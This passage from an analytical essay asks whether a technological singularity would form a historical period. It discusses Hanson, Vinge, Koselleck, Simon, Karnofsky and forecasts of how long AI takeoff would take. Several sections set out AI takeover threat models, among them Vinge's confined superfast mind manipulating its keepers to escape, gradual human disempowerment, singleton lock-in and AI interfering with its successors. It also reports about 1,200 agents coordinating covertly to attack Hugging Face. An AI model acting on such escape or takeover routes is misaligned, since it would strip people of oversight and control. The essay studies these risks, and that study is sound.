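| Spread of farming from Greece to Britain | Nearly 3,000 years |
| British Industrial Revolution, by its usual dates | About 70 years |
| From Britain's first water-powered cotton mill (1771) to a half-urban population | About 80 years |
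| From the same mill until few Britons lived in pre-industrial conditions | Well over a century |

Stearns is right that the change could be important despite slow growth, but Crafts's figures are evidence against defining a revolution by its speed. At 2 per cent a year, output takes 35 years to double. The change was revolutionary because it continued, and because people ended up living in ways their great-grandparents would not have recognised.

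If the singularity took several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of AI's economic effects, it would last about as long as the Industrial Revolution, and historians could treat it in the same way. Its length would raise a new problem for them only if the takeoff were fast.

### A threshold has no minimum length

The simplest solution is to treat a fast singularity as a threshold between two periods, which would not need to last long. According to Books and Ideas, French universities commonly divide history at 476, when the Western Roman Empire fell, 1492, when Columbus reached the Americas, and 1789, when the French Revolution began. Columbus's landing took only a morning, but it still serves as a boundary. Geologists likewise end the Cretaceous period with an asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which left a thin layer of clay.

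A change of any length, even an instantaneous one, can be a threshold between historical periods, but its importance depends on the periods on either side. In 476 a general deposed a teenage Roman emperor who controlled little more than Italy, and the year became a boundary because no lasting western empire followed. By the same standard, if a machine surpassed every human mind in 2028 but life in 2100 was much like life now, 2028 would not be a threshold in world history.

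Transitions between periods also tend to look longer when historians study them closely. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg, whose work Weidner describes, found neither continuity nor a clean break between the Middle Ages and modern times. He compared Nicholas of Cusa and Giordano Bruno, who were born more than a century apart but expressed very similar ideas about the universe, sometimes in identical words. He argued that Cusa's ideas still belonged to a medieval way of thinking and Bruno's to a modern one. Similarly, German historians who could not agree on when antiquity ended created the period of late antiquity to cover the transition.

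Whether a change counts as a threshold or a period can depend on the scale of the history. A takeoff of 17 months would get a line in a book covering ten thousand years, but it could fill several chapters in a history of AI research, with historians dividing it into early and late phases and disagreeing about when each began.

The French historian Marc Bloch warned that real boundaries have wide margins. According to ISKO, some archives handle this by recording four dates for a period: its earliest and latest possible start, and its earliest and latest possible end. Altman's essay implies that the singularity had started by June 2025, while Kurzweil puts it in 2045. That is a margin of twenty years for something that might last three weeks, which would make the singularity almost useless as a period. It would still work well as a threshold, because twenty years is tiny compared with the thousands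 of years before it. Later historians could probably narrow the margin, although they would still have to agree on what counted as the start.

### Fifteen weeks of farming

A fast singularity might still be a period if historians measured periods by how much happens in them. Hanson offers a way to do this, since he measures each of his growth modes by how many times output doubled while it dominated. Farming lasted for 7.6 doublings, which multiplied output about 190 times and took nearly seven thousand years. His preferred model gives the next mode a doubling time of about two weeks:

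7.6 doublings × 2 weeks = 15.2 weeks

With his three more exact estimates of the doubling time, the same growth would take about 10, 16 or 17.5 weeks. If the next mode went through 16 doublings, the number he counts for the growth of animal brains, it would last about 32 weeks with a doubling time of two weeks.

Hanson also considers a much slower case, in which output doubles every two years. Even if this growth mode lasted for twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would be over in forty years. He thinks growth would very probably reach physical limits within a few decades.

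The Hundred Days, Napoleon's return to power in 1815, is a named historical period that lasted 110 days, from his arrival in Paris to the return of Louis XVIII. But it is a period in the history of France, and its unity comes from one man's attempt to rule again.

A number of doublings can't be enough to make a historical period, because the bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes and complete 7.6 doublings in about two and a half hours. Farming's seven thousand years matter to historians because people invented writing, founded cities and most of the major religions, and lived through nearly three hundred generations. An economy that grew 190-fold in 15 weeks might produce similar novelty, or it might mostly produce more computers. Fifteen weeks is also shorter than a pregnancy, and few parliaments could pass a serious law about the change in that time.

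Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes some of those who might live through so short a period. An "em" is a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, which thinks and feels as that person would but can run at different speeds. Hanson expected typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than people, and their economy to double roughly every month. The whole age might last only a year or two on the calendar. In two years, a typical em would experience about two thousand years, roughly the time since the Roman emperor Augustus.

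Hanson's age of ems would be a historical period for ems but something closer to a threshold for biological people, who would barely have time to notice it. A typical em, running at a thousand times human speed, would experience a month as 83 years, so ems could have careers, traditions and long-running disputes within the period. Their world might even feel fairly stable, because the economy would double only about once in 83 years of a typical em's life. At today's growth rate, people see it double in about 23 years.

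His solution works only if someone inside the fast machines experiences the time. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and AI companies have taken a different approach. Their systems can do a great deal of work in a short time, but people disagree about whether they experience anything. If they don't, then however much they compute in two years, nobody experiences more than two years of life.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a less extreme case, in which AI brings about a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate it by compressing the developments of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted about 31 hours, and the American and Soviet leaders would have had to make the same decisions with hardly any sleep.

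That comparison speeds up everything, but AI would speed up some things far more than others. The United States held 25 presidential elections in the century that ended in 2025, and it would hold two or three in the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. That decade would contain a century's worth of inventions, but far fewer elections, court cases and childhoods than a century does. Historians could call it a period because people invented things far faster than they could decide what to do about them. This seems a better reason than the number of inventions.

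### Koselleck on acceleration

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought that modern times had felt accelerated from the beginning. Before the eighteenth century, in his account, most Europeans expected their lives to be much like their parents'. Then politics and technology began to change so quickly that experience became a poor guide to the future. He pointed out that coaches became much faster, mainly because of better roads, before railways replaced them. He called the century from about 1750 to 1850 the *Sattelzeit*, or "saddle period". Woolf describes it as connecting the periods before and after the French Revolution.

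Koselleck also discussed a late Roman prophecy, attributed to the Tiburtine Sibyl, that before the end of the world years would shrink to months, months to weeks and weeks to days. The pattern is much like Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings. Koselleck stressed that in the prophecy God shortens time itself, whereas in modern acceleration the calendar runs normally and people fit more change into it.

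His account gives historians a reason not to treat the singularity as a new period. If people have felt time speeding up since about 1750, a further speed-up might be a continuation of modernity. Vinge's claim that the future would become impossible to foresee would then describe the extreme case of a familiar trend, in which experience becomes a less reliable guide to the future.

Koselleck also pictured historical time as several layers, each with its own rhythm and speed. According to ISKO, this calls into question whether stable periods are possible. A takeoff in AI research could take a year, while a new power station takes five years to build and a child takes eighteen to grow up. Any start and end dates for the singularity would fit only one of these layers.

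### Simon's unprecedented change

Zoltán Boldizsár Simon, a theorist of history who has worked at Bielefeld and Leiden, thinks that calling the singularity a further stage of modernity misses what people find new about it. His argument in Simon (2018), *History Begins in the Future*, starts from the meaning of the word "history":

1. To say that something has a history is to say that it changes over time.
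2. Change is possible only if the future can differ from the past and the present.
3. So an idea of history depends on an idea of the future, and when one changes, the other has to change as well.

He supports this with Francis Fukuyama's claim that liberal democracy was the end of history. If nobody can improve on liberal democracy, no large change remains, and history in this sense stops. Giving up the open future therefore means giving up change and history too.

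Enlightenment philosophers expected a better future and wrote histories that led up to it. The French philosopher Condorcet, writing in hiding during the Revolution, divided human history into ten epochs. The first begins with people living in small groups, the ninth ends with the French Republic, and the tenth is the future progress of humanity. Simon argues that this last epoch organises all the others, because the earlier ones matter only as steps towards it. Humanity changes a great deal over the ten epochs but remains the subject of the history throughout.

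| | Condorcet's kind of history | Unprecedented change |
|---|---|---|
| Who changes | One subject, humanity, which stays recognisable | A new subject replaces the old one |
| How change happens | In stages of development | Through a break |
| What the future is | The fulfilment of something present from the start | Something with no origin in the past |

Simon's example of the second kind is the technological singularity. He expects the same of other imagined futures, such as nuclear war and a climate catastrophe. In his 2019 book, *History in Times of Unprecedented Change*, he doubts whether even the phrase "epochal transformation" is suitable, since it suggests one more stage in human affairs.

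Kurzweil's six epochs fit Condorcet's view of history, since each prepares the next. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, also say they are continuing the Enlightenment. Simon rejects this claim in an interview, *Runaway futures, technology and the collapse of understanding* (Simon and Narita, 2020). He says Enlightenment thinkers wanted to perfect human beings, and a being that is better than human is no longer human.

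Simon also thinks that looking for precedents can make people complacent. When scientists proposed the Anthropocene, an age in which people alter the whole planet, historians began debating whether it started with steam engines, early farming or the first human hunters. Simon says that telling a climate conference the Anthropocene began eleven thousand years ago is hardly an adequate response to a call for action. Presenting the singularity as the latest in a series of milestones carries the same risk, because it can make the singularity look like something people have been through before.

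In *The Epochal Event*, Simon (2020) gives that name to a group of events that includes the singularity, mass extinction, and the crossing of limits in the Earth's climate and ecosystems. In *The Role of History in an Anthropocenic Knowledge Regime*, Simon (2021) explains that an epochal event produces a new order of things, so being the first of its kind is not enough. A cat having a purple kitten, or a substitute scoring a hat-trick in a Champions League final, would be a first, but there have been cats and goals before. Simon prefers to call the result of an epochal event a "disconnection" between past and future, because even a discontinuity leaves people within the order they know.

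Simon's claim is about how people in the West imagine the future. He says that "unprecedented" describes how people perceive a change, and that his argument doesn't depend on whether the change ever happens. He may well be right about the perception, but his case is weaker that a real singularity would not fit into ordinary history.

A new subject can have an origin. *Homo sapiens* was once a new kind of being, and biologists explain its origin with a continuous story about earlier species. AI's origin is even better documented. People designed it, paid for it and trained it largely on human writing, so a historian could trace a superintelligence back through its predecessors to the 1956 Dartmouth meeting and beyond. That history might not explain what the superintelligence did next, but histories of the French monarchy don't explain Napoleon's decisions either.

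Simon partly anticipates this problem. He accepts that nobody can understand something wholly unlike everything they know, so he proposes treating the past as a series of unprecedented changes too. But then the singularity does have precedents, at least in kind. A series of subjects, each replacing the last, also divides time into periods, so his argument still relies on periodisation, though it changes what the periods are periods of.

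His definition does not formally depend on how long the change takes, although the length probably affects how convincing the definition is. If machines replaced people as the main actors in history within a month, historians could easily believe in a disconnection. If people merged with their machines over sixty years, somewhat more slowly than Kurzweil expects, each generation would recognise the next, and no one could find the point at which the human subject ended.

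### Naming an age before it is over

There is good reason to doubt that people can describe the singularity as a period or a threshold in advance, as all this assumes. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that historians constantly describe events by their later consequences. His best-known example is the sentence "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", which is true, but nobody could have known it in 1618. For the same reason, people in 2026 cannot know that the singularity began this year, even if it did.

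People have nevertheless given their own times names that lasted. In 1784 Immanuel Kant wrote that he lived in an age of enlightenment, though not in an enlightened age, and historians still use the name. Weidner notes that people in the modern age, unlike those in earlier ages, see their own age as a new beginning. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote about an industrial revolution in 1837, before most of the world's industrialisation had happened.

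But many early names for a period don't last. Journalists announced the Atomic Age in 1945 and the Space Age in 1957, and neither became a standard division of world history. People can name an age after a real invention and still misjudge how much else it will change. These cases are a better guide to the announcements of 2025 and 2026 than Kant's example is.

The British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the idea that the Earth regulates itself somewhat like a living thing, chose a geological name. In *Novacene* (2019), he argued that the Anthropocene had begun in 1712 with Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and was already giving way to a new age. In the Novacene, he predicted, electronic beings that design and build themselves would think about ten thousand times faster than people. He expected them to keep the planet cool for their own sake, which would also help the rest of life.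 His scheme doesn't depend on how quickly these beings arrive, because he named the long age he hoped would follow their arrival.

Geologists will be hard to persuade that Lovelock's Novacene is an epoch. They divide the Earth's past at agreed reference points in layers of rock, and the current epoch, the Holocene, has lasted about 11,700 years. In 2024 they rejected a proposal to add the Anthropocene as an epoch starting in 1952, partly because it was so short and recent. Lovelock's Anthropocene is about three centuries long, and his Novacene has barely started. He distinguishes the two by how energy is used. In the Anthropocene people turned stored sunlight into work, and in the Novacene machines will turn sunlight into information. Other scientists have also divided the Earth's history by the kinds of energy that living things could exploit, so his approach is reasonable, but it doesn't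 make the Novacene a geological unit.

The objection that nobody can name a period in advance is weakest against the fastest forecasts. If the transition took 15 weeks and people were still writing history afterwards, historians could start dating it the following year. They would keep revising their view of its importance, just as the Great War became known as the First World War only after there was a second. If the transition took forty years, many people who remembered its beginning would die before anyone could say when it had ended.

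## What would be different afterwards

Whether the singularity would deserve a place in history beside farming or industry depends on how different life would be after it. People who expect a singularity mostly predict some mixture of five changes: nobody could foresee events, a new kind of mind would exist, people would lose control of their own affairs, they would merge with their machines, and the results would last more or less for ever. The arguments for these changes are largely separate, and some would be hard to combine.

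### The opaque wall

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". To them, even a civilisation spread over a few planets now seemed to belong to beings no human author could describe.

Vinge argued mostly by analogy, but his reasoning seems to go like this:

1. To predict what a mind will do, someone has to work out what it will think of.
2. A lesser mind cannot work out everything that a much greater mind will think of.
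3. After the singularity, much greater minds will decide most of what happens.
4. So people cannot predict what will happen after the singularity.

The first step is false for many predictions, although the second is close to true by definition. A weak chess player cannot guess a champion program's next move, but can be sure that the program will win and that its bishops will stay on the diagonals, because the player knows the program's goal and the rules it must follow. The argument therefore rules out only predictions that require reproducing the greater mind's reasoning.

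Many of the best replies to Vinge come from a debate that Robin Hanson organised in 1998. As Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and then anyone could join in on a mailing list for two weeks.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that the laws of physics let people learn what a superintelligence could not build without knowing what it would build. As far as anyone knows, no mind, however clever, can send a signal faster than light. He added that people are still discovering limits of this kind. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen was much less confident about predicting a superintelligence's politics or economics.

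Nick Bostrom was more hopeful about economics, and thought ordinary economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of superintelligences if several competed. He also argued that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values could say roughly where the world was heading. They might still be unable to predict the details. For example, they might know that a superintelligence's goal was to maximise pleasure but have no idea what the universe would look like as a result.

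The programmer Hal Finney examined the common comparison of people facing superintelligences to insects facing people. A butterfly understands nothing about human life, but it avoids large animals, and that rule works well against a child with a net. Lice and cockroaches even benefit from living near people. Finney suggested that people might predict superintelligences in the same limited way, perhaps by reasoning about natural selection, since the minds that survive and spread will tend to be those that are good at it. This is limited comfort, because the butterfly's rule doesn't protect it from insecticide or from a farmer who ploughs up its meadow.

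Hanson thought comparisons with animals were misleading. A goldfish cannot understand people because it cannot think abstractly, but people can think abstractly and can work in groups on things that no single member understands. He expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people look, as it always has.

In his answers, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He settled on the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", although his intuition still favoured the stronger one. He had also come to find Hanson's view more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but have extraordinarily good intuition, because so much unconscious work would support it.

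The milder claim is easy to accept, and it avoids a problem in Vinge's original paper, which calls the time after the singularity unknowable and then describes it at some length. Hanson begged him to give up the word because his admirers were using it to stop others from thinking about the subject. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating, and that if the takeoff was slow, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

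Bostrom made a more serious objection to strict unpredictability. If people could know nothing about the outcome, they would have no reason to build a superintelligence one way rather than another. Anyone who tries to make the singularity go well, or who says that it will bring merger, disempowerment or permanent rule, is assuming that they can predict some of it.

### Faster minds and stranger ones

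Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. He argued that locking up even this kind of mind would not work, and asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Each of the masters' days would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to escape. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, or more than 50,000 years of its own.

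Max More, a philosopher who took part in Hanson's debate, thought fast minds would change the world less than this suggests, and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Fast minds would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and would need money and cooperation from slower people. He also doubted that they would quickly become cleverer, since billions of human minds have not worked out how to raise themselves above the human level.

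Vinge used the term "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from a human one in more than speed. He thought speeding up a dog's brain would not produce human insight, though he allowed that rewiring it first might change the result. He could not say exactly what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he thought it could probably communicate far faster than speech or writing allows.

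Faster communication could blur the line between one mind and another. People exchange thoughts slowly, so each person remains clearly separate. Vinge imagined minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves, growing to deal with a hard problem and shrinking afterwards. He thought the usual ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume "isolated, immutable minds". Suppose a mind copies itself, the copy commits a murder, and the two merge before the police arrive. Punishing the merged mind would mean punishing one that is partly innocent, but releasing it would free a murderer.

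In a 1996 essay attached to his answers, Vinge took some comfort from the way bacteria of very different types exchange genes. This allows a useful trait, such as antibiotic resistance, to outlive the strain in which it arose. Similarly, a bankrupt company's knowledge often ends up with its rivals. He hoped that competition between superhuman minds would work like this, with the losers continuing as parts of something else. He still found the prospect frightening, because most people regard a lasting self as the foundation of their existence.

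Counting AIs is already a problem on a small scale. According to GovAI, OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and attacked Hugging Face. Someone could reasonably count them as 1,200 agents, one group, or the two models they ran on. *How to Count AIs* (2026) examines this kind of question in law, where an AI agent has to be identified before anyone can decide who is liable for what it did.

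One objection is that minds of this sort have existed for centuries. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, noted that no one person was said to understand a whole Boeing 747, and that companies in Silicon Valley constantly form, merge and break up. He thought direct links between brains would make such groups more efficient without changing much about what they do, but he accepted that the links would be revolutionary for the individuals involved. That seems right, since an engineer remains the same person after a day's work at Boeing, and someone whose brain was linked to others might not.

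### Who would be in charge

Good's hopes for the ultraintelligent machine depended on its being docile. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence of his idea, which was that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The comparison is weak, because rabbits did not design people or choose what people would want. Vinge's better argument was about competition. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would probably also make it less capable than a machine without them, so people trying to beat their rivals would be drawn to the more dangerous kind. He thought legal bans would fail for the same reason, because they would only ensure that someone else built the machine first.

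People could also lose control without any machine disobeying them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these systems cannot run without people:

- **The economy.** Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on things that people want. About 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour for over a century.
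- **The state.** Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even dictators a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content.
- **Culture.** An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.

If AI did most of the work, collected most of the income and produced most of the culture, these pressures would weaken even if nobody wanted them to. Firms and governments that replaced people would gain an advantage over those that refused. Problems in one system would also spread to the others. For example, a company that no longer needed workers could spend its profits lobbying against laws to protect them.

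Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have a shrinking share of control over what happens. Their cultural example is many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have better means than ever of making and sharing their art but little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to get food, land or energy because AI-run businesses could pay more for the same resources.

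*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. By this test, a government that hands its tax office to AI but could take it back the following year has not permanently lost control, though it might later if nobody still knew how to do the work.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) used a bargaining model to ask how long humans' and AI's need for each other could protect people. Humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how productively humans can use resources. Before AI, humans have everything (x = 1) and s is 1. If AI raises s to 10, they are as well off as before with a tenth of the resources, because sx is again 1.

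The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If the AI cares nothing about people, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

θ < 1 − 1/s

as long as a share of 1/s is also enough to keep people working. With s at 10, the AI gains from paying people their tenth if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. If it could manage 95 per cent of its output alone, no such deal exists. When θ reaches 1, no value of s is high enough.

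The condition does not include the AI's capability, so even a brilliant machine would have a reason to pay human technicians if it needed them, while a mediocre one that needed nobody would not. People might instead protect themselves by threatening damage, but Mohseni points out that the same damage matters less to an AI that can produce more. Without either kind of leverage, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them enough. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI will become independent of people as it improves.

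Other views are more hopeful, and Mohseni summarises some of them. Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with no need for people would also have less reason to harm them. Hanson expects people to live on income from property, much as pensioners do, under laws that humans and machines both accept. But pensioners vote, and most have friends and relatives who work. It is unclear who would make the machines obey the law if everyone had retired.

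Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more fundamentally to gradual disempowerment, arguing that real societies contain people who organise and resist, and who sometimes reverse a trend. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster with little resistance. Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of a singularity could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any machine does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

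Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons why it might fail. *How to Count AIs* notes that people could still vote and regulate AI, but a government funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to listen to its voters. Jedlička's objection seems strongest against absolute disempowerment, because people notice when they cannot afford food. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, in which most people's lives might improve while their influence declined.

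*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even if it lost direct control of AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has no control over the surgeon but has usually decided whether to have the operation.

### Joining the machines

Kurzweil answers that people would not lose to machines because the two would not be separate. Brain implants would gradually take over nearly all of a person's thinking, but he thinks they would remain the same person throughout because each step would be so small.

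In 1993 Vinge also hoped that people "would become their own successors". He thought improving human minds was probably easier than building new ones, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far that looks wrong, because AI companies have built systems that prove famous conjectures, while brain implants are still mostly for people who are ill or disabled.

His account of the engineering suggests why. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to people paralysed by a stroke. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast connection without giving up an existing sense would be even harder. He suggested that the electrodes might have to be in place while the brain was forming, which would exclude adults, and proposed trying this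 in animal embryos first.

The human part of a merged person might also soon have nothing to contribute. Vinge recommended chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Garry Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and for some years a good team could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. If the same happened to thinking in general, a merged person might keep the biological brain mainly out of sentiment.

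It is also doubtful whether the person would survive in any sense that mattered to them. Vinge thought a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. A mind that did grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's paper in 1998, called this kind of improvement "death forward". His solution was for people to think of themselves as processes rather than fixed things. Some people will find that satisfying, but they would have to change their idea of survival to count the merger as surviving.

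Merging with machines would not necessarily be safer, either. One of Vinge's reviewers warned that improving individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Anyone who refused implants, or couldn't pay for them, would be in much the same position as people facing a separate superintelligence.

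### Making it last

Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world in which a single agency makes the most important decisions and can prevent any threat to its position. That agency could be a world government, a dictator or an AI. In *Superintelligence*, he argues that a fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely, because the leading project could finish before its nearest rival had properly begun. A six-month lead would be decisive in a three-month takeoff but would hardly matter in one that lasted thirty years.

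A singleton might be able to stay in power far longer than any past regime. Past regimes have fallen or changed course when rulers died and their successors wanted different things, when soldiers changed sides, or when rivals caught up. An AI need not age, and it could compare itself with stored copies to check that its aims had not changed. If AI systems also served as the army and the police, rebels would have no soldiers or officers to win over. Whoever set up the first such system could perhaps keep a constitution or a moral code in force for a very long time.

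In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill discusses several ways this could happen. He uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the idea that a regime does not need a permanent way to secure itself at the start. If it can secure itself for fifty years, and in that time develops the means to secure itself for a thousand, it may never become vulnerable.

A country or company might not need force to dominate the others. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country or company that claimed resources in space first could outgrow everyone else. A brief technological lead would then become a lasting material one. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* makes a similar point about other star systems. Their first owners might trade them or give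 them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

Hanson disagrees about how long this could last, arguing in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That may be a good reason not to say "for ever", but people living under the regime would take little comfort from it, since a billion years is more than three thousand times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

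In Mohseni's model, if some variants of an AI spread faster because they keep more resources for themselves, the population stays loyal only while someone reliably punishes the disloyal ones. The same should apply to a singleton's own machines. It would have to police them for as long as it wanted to rule, and a mistake could be as serious after ten thousand years as in the first year.

Permanence also conflicts with other changes that people expect. If a government fixed its values in 2030 and machines enforced them for a million years, people in 2030 could predict a good deal about that period, so the future would not be hidden behind an opaque wall. A fixed moral code also does not fit easily with Vinge's minds that constantly merge and divide, unless every new combination keeps the same values.

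### Months or decades

The GovAI paper by Alan Chan and his co-authors describes three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from advanced AI. All three are worse when the change is fast.

Society might be unable to adapt in time. For example, AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus would spread by itself, while people would have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person after another. Computer security might be less of a problem, since attack and defence are both mostly software and could speed up together.

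Human oversight might also weaken. As people did less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice mistakes and would gradually lose the expertise to correct them. An AI system with aims of its own could then interfere with the development of its successors.

The checks that governments, companies and states place on one another might stop working, because they depend on no one being able to outthink everyone else. A country with a small military lead could turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming might attack first. In 1998, Vinge imagined two countries racing to build a military superintelligence and taking ever greater risks in the final hours. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

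Chan and his co-authors also give reasons why things might go better. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it became so in general, which would give people some warning. It could also speed up safety research. New technology might spread widely enough to stop anyone from getting far ahead, and progress in areas where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable. The warning has arguably begun, since AI now does outstanding work in mathematics. Whether people will have enough time depends on how soon the same systems become as good at everything else.

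The five changes depend on speed to different degrees.

| Change | If the transition takes months | If it takes decades |
|---|---|---|
| Events become unpredictable | People have to foresee the whole change before it starts | People can correct their forecasts as they go, but the distant future may be just as obscure |
| A new kind of mind | It appears before there are laws or customs for dealing with it | The mind may be equally strange, but people have time to get used to it |
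| Loss of human direction | An AI, or a few people who control one, take power | Firms and governments stop needing people |
| Merger | Possible only afterwards, with technology that AI supplies | People can join step by step |
| Permanence | A small lead can become lasting control | Someone has to stay ahead for decades, or rivals have to agree on what to fix |

Only strong superhumanity would be much the same whether the transition was fast or slow, since it depends on what the new minds are like. People could merge with machines before superintelligence only if the transition were slow, because testing and approving a single implant can take many years. Permanence is most likely after a fast transition.

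People could lose control in either a fast or a slow transition, but in different ways. Vinge hoped for a slow one because he thought it would be much safer, and it would reduce the danger of a sudden seizure of power. But it would also give firms and governments time to replace people. If the transition took only a year, most companies would still employ humans afterwards, and most states would still rely on the taxes those workers pay. How much this protected people would depend on how quickly a superintelligence could build its own robots and power stations.

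## How important it would be in history

Anyone who expects several of these changes will probably think the singularity would be one of the most important events ever. In 1993 Vinge predicted change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He explained that animals adapt mainly through natural selection, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected the world after the singularity to differ from the human past as much as people differ from other animals.

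Good claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. People and their ancestors made every invention from the stone axe to the computer. After this one, they could leave inventing to machines, though Good did not say they would have to stop.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, makes a much more detailed case in *Most Important Century* (2021). He argues that the twenty-first century could be the most important ever, mainly because AI might automate science and technology. Humans as we know them would then stop being the main force in world events, so this century would be their best chance to influence what comes next. It would also be the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because whatever replaced humans would found stable civilisations that filled the galaxy for billions of years.

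If AI of this kind arrives by 2100, Karnofsky gives the first outcome at least a 50 per cent chance and the second at least 25 per cent. In 2021 he put the chance of such AI arriving by then at about two-thirds, so his overall chances are at least one in three for the first outcome and one in six for the second.

Karnofsky admits that the idea of living at such an important time sounds like a delusion of grandeur, and says this kept him sceptical for years. But he argues that the alternatives are strange too. If people needed another 100,000 years before they could settle the galaxy, instead of the next hundred, the difference would be narrower than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's whole history. People alive today would still be living almost exactly when an empty galaxy began to fill up. He thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that nobody ever settles it, but he would find it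 odd to be nearly certain of that. He says signs of intelligent life elsewhere would change his mind a good deal, since whatever had kept other species from spreading would probably stop humans as well.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks that nothing so special could be happening now. But 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, and the chart gives no reason to pick this century over the others. Karnofsky's case for this century depends on his forecasts about AI.

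### Four measures of importance

An event can be important because it changes a great deal, happens quickly, or is irreversible, or because people alive at the time can influence what follows. Events often rank high on some of these measures and low on others.

A slow change can matter far more than a fast one. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in about ten minutes on 3 September 1967. Vaccination took from 1796 to 1980 to wipe out smallpox, which killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. Vinge himself compares the singularity to the rise of human life, which was slow. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone took up farming.

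The size of an event's effects also doesn't determine whether they can be reversed. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans, but the population recovered within about two centuries. Nobody can bring back the dodo, but its extinction changed very little else. Even human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill guesses that if people died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. He also gives aliens about an even chance of eventually settling this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth does.

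Influence is the hardest of the four to judge. The asteroid that ended the Cretaceous had enormous effects, but no creature alive at the time could do anything about it. MacAskill describes an opposite case, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics. That person would have had great influence even if they never used it.

| Claim | What makes the event important | What would count against it |
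|---|---|---|
| Vinge: comparable to the rise of human life | Size | In 2200 people still run the world in familiar ways |
| Good: the last invention people need make | Size | People go on making useful inventions that machines cannot |
| Karnofsky: most important century for humanity | Size and influence | People are still the main force in 2100, or nobody could have affected the outcome |
| Karnofsky: most important century for the galaxy | Irreversibility and influence | Later civilisations keep changing direction |

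None of these claims depends on the change being fast. But if it were fast, a century might be too long a period to single out. Karnofsky imagines someone in the Scientific Revolution claiming to live in the most important millennium, a digital person in 2080 claiming the most important decade, and that person's even faster successors claiming the most important day. He thinks they could all be right. If the transition took 17 months, the rest of the century would matter mainly for how people prepared for it and lived with the result.

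### The hinge of history

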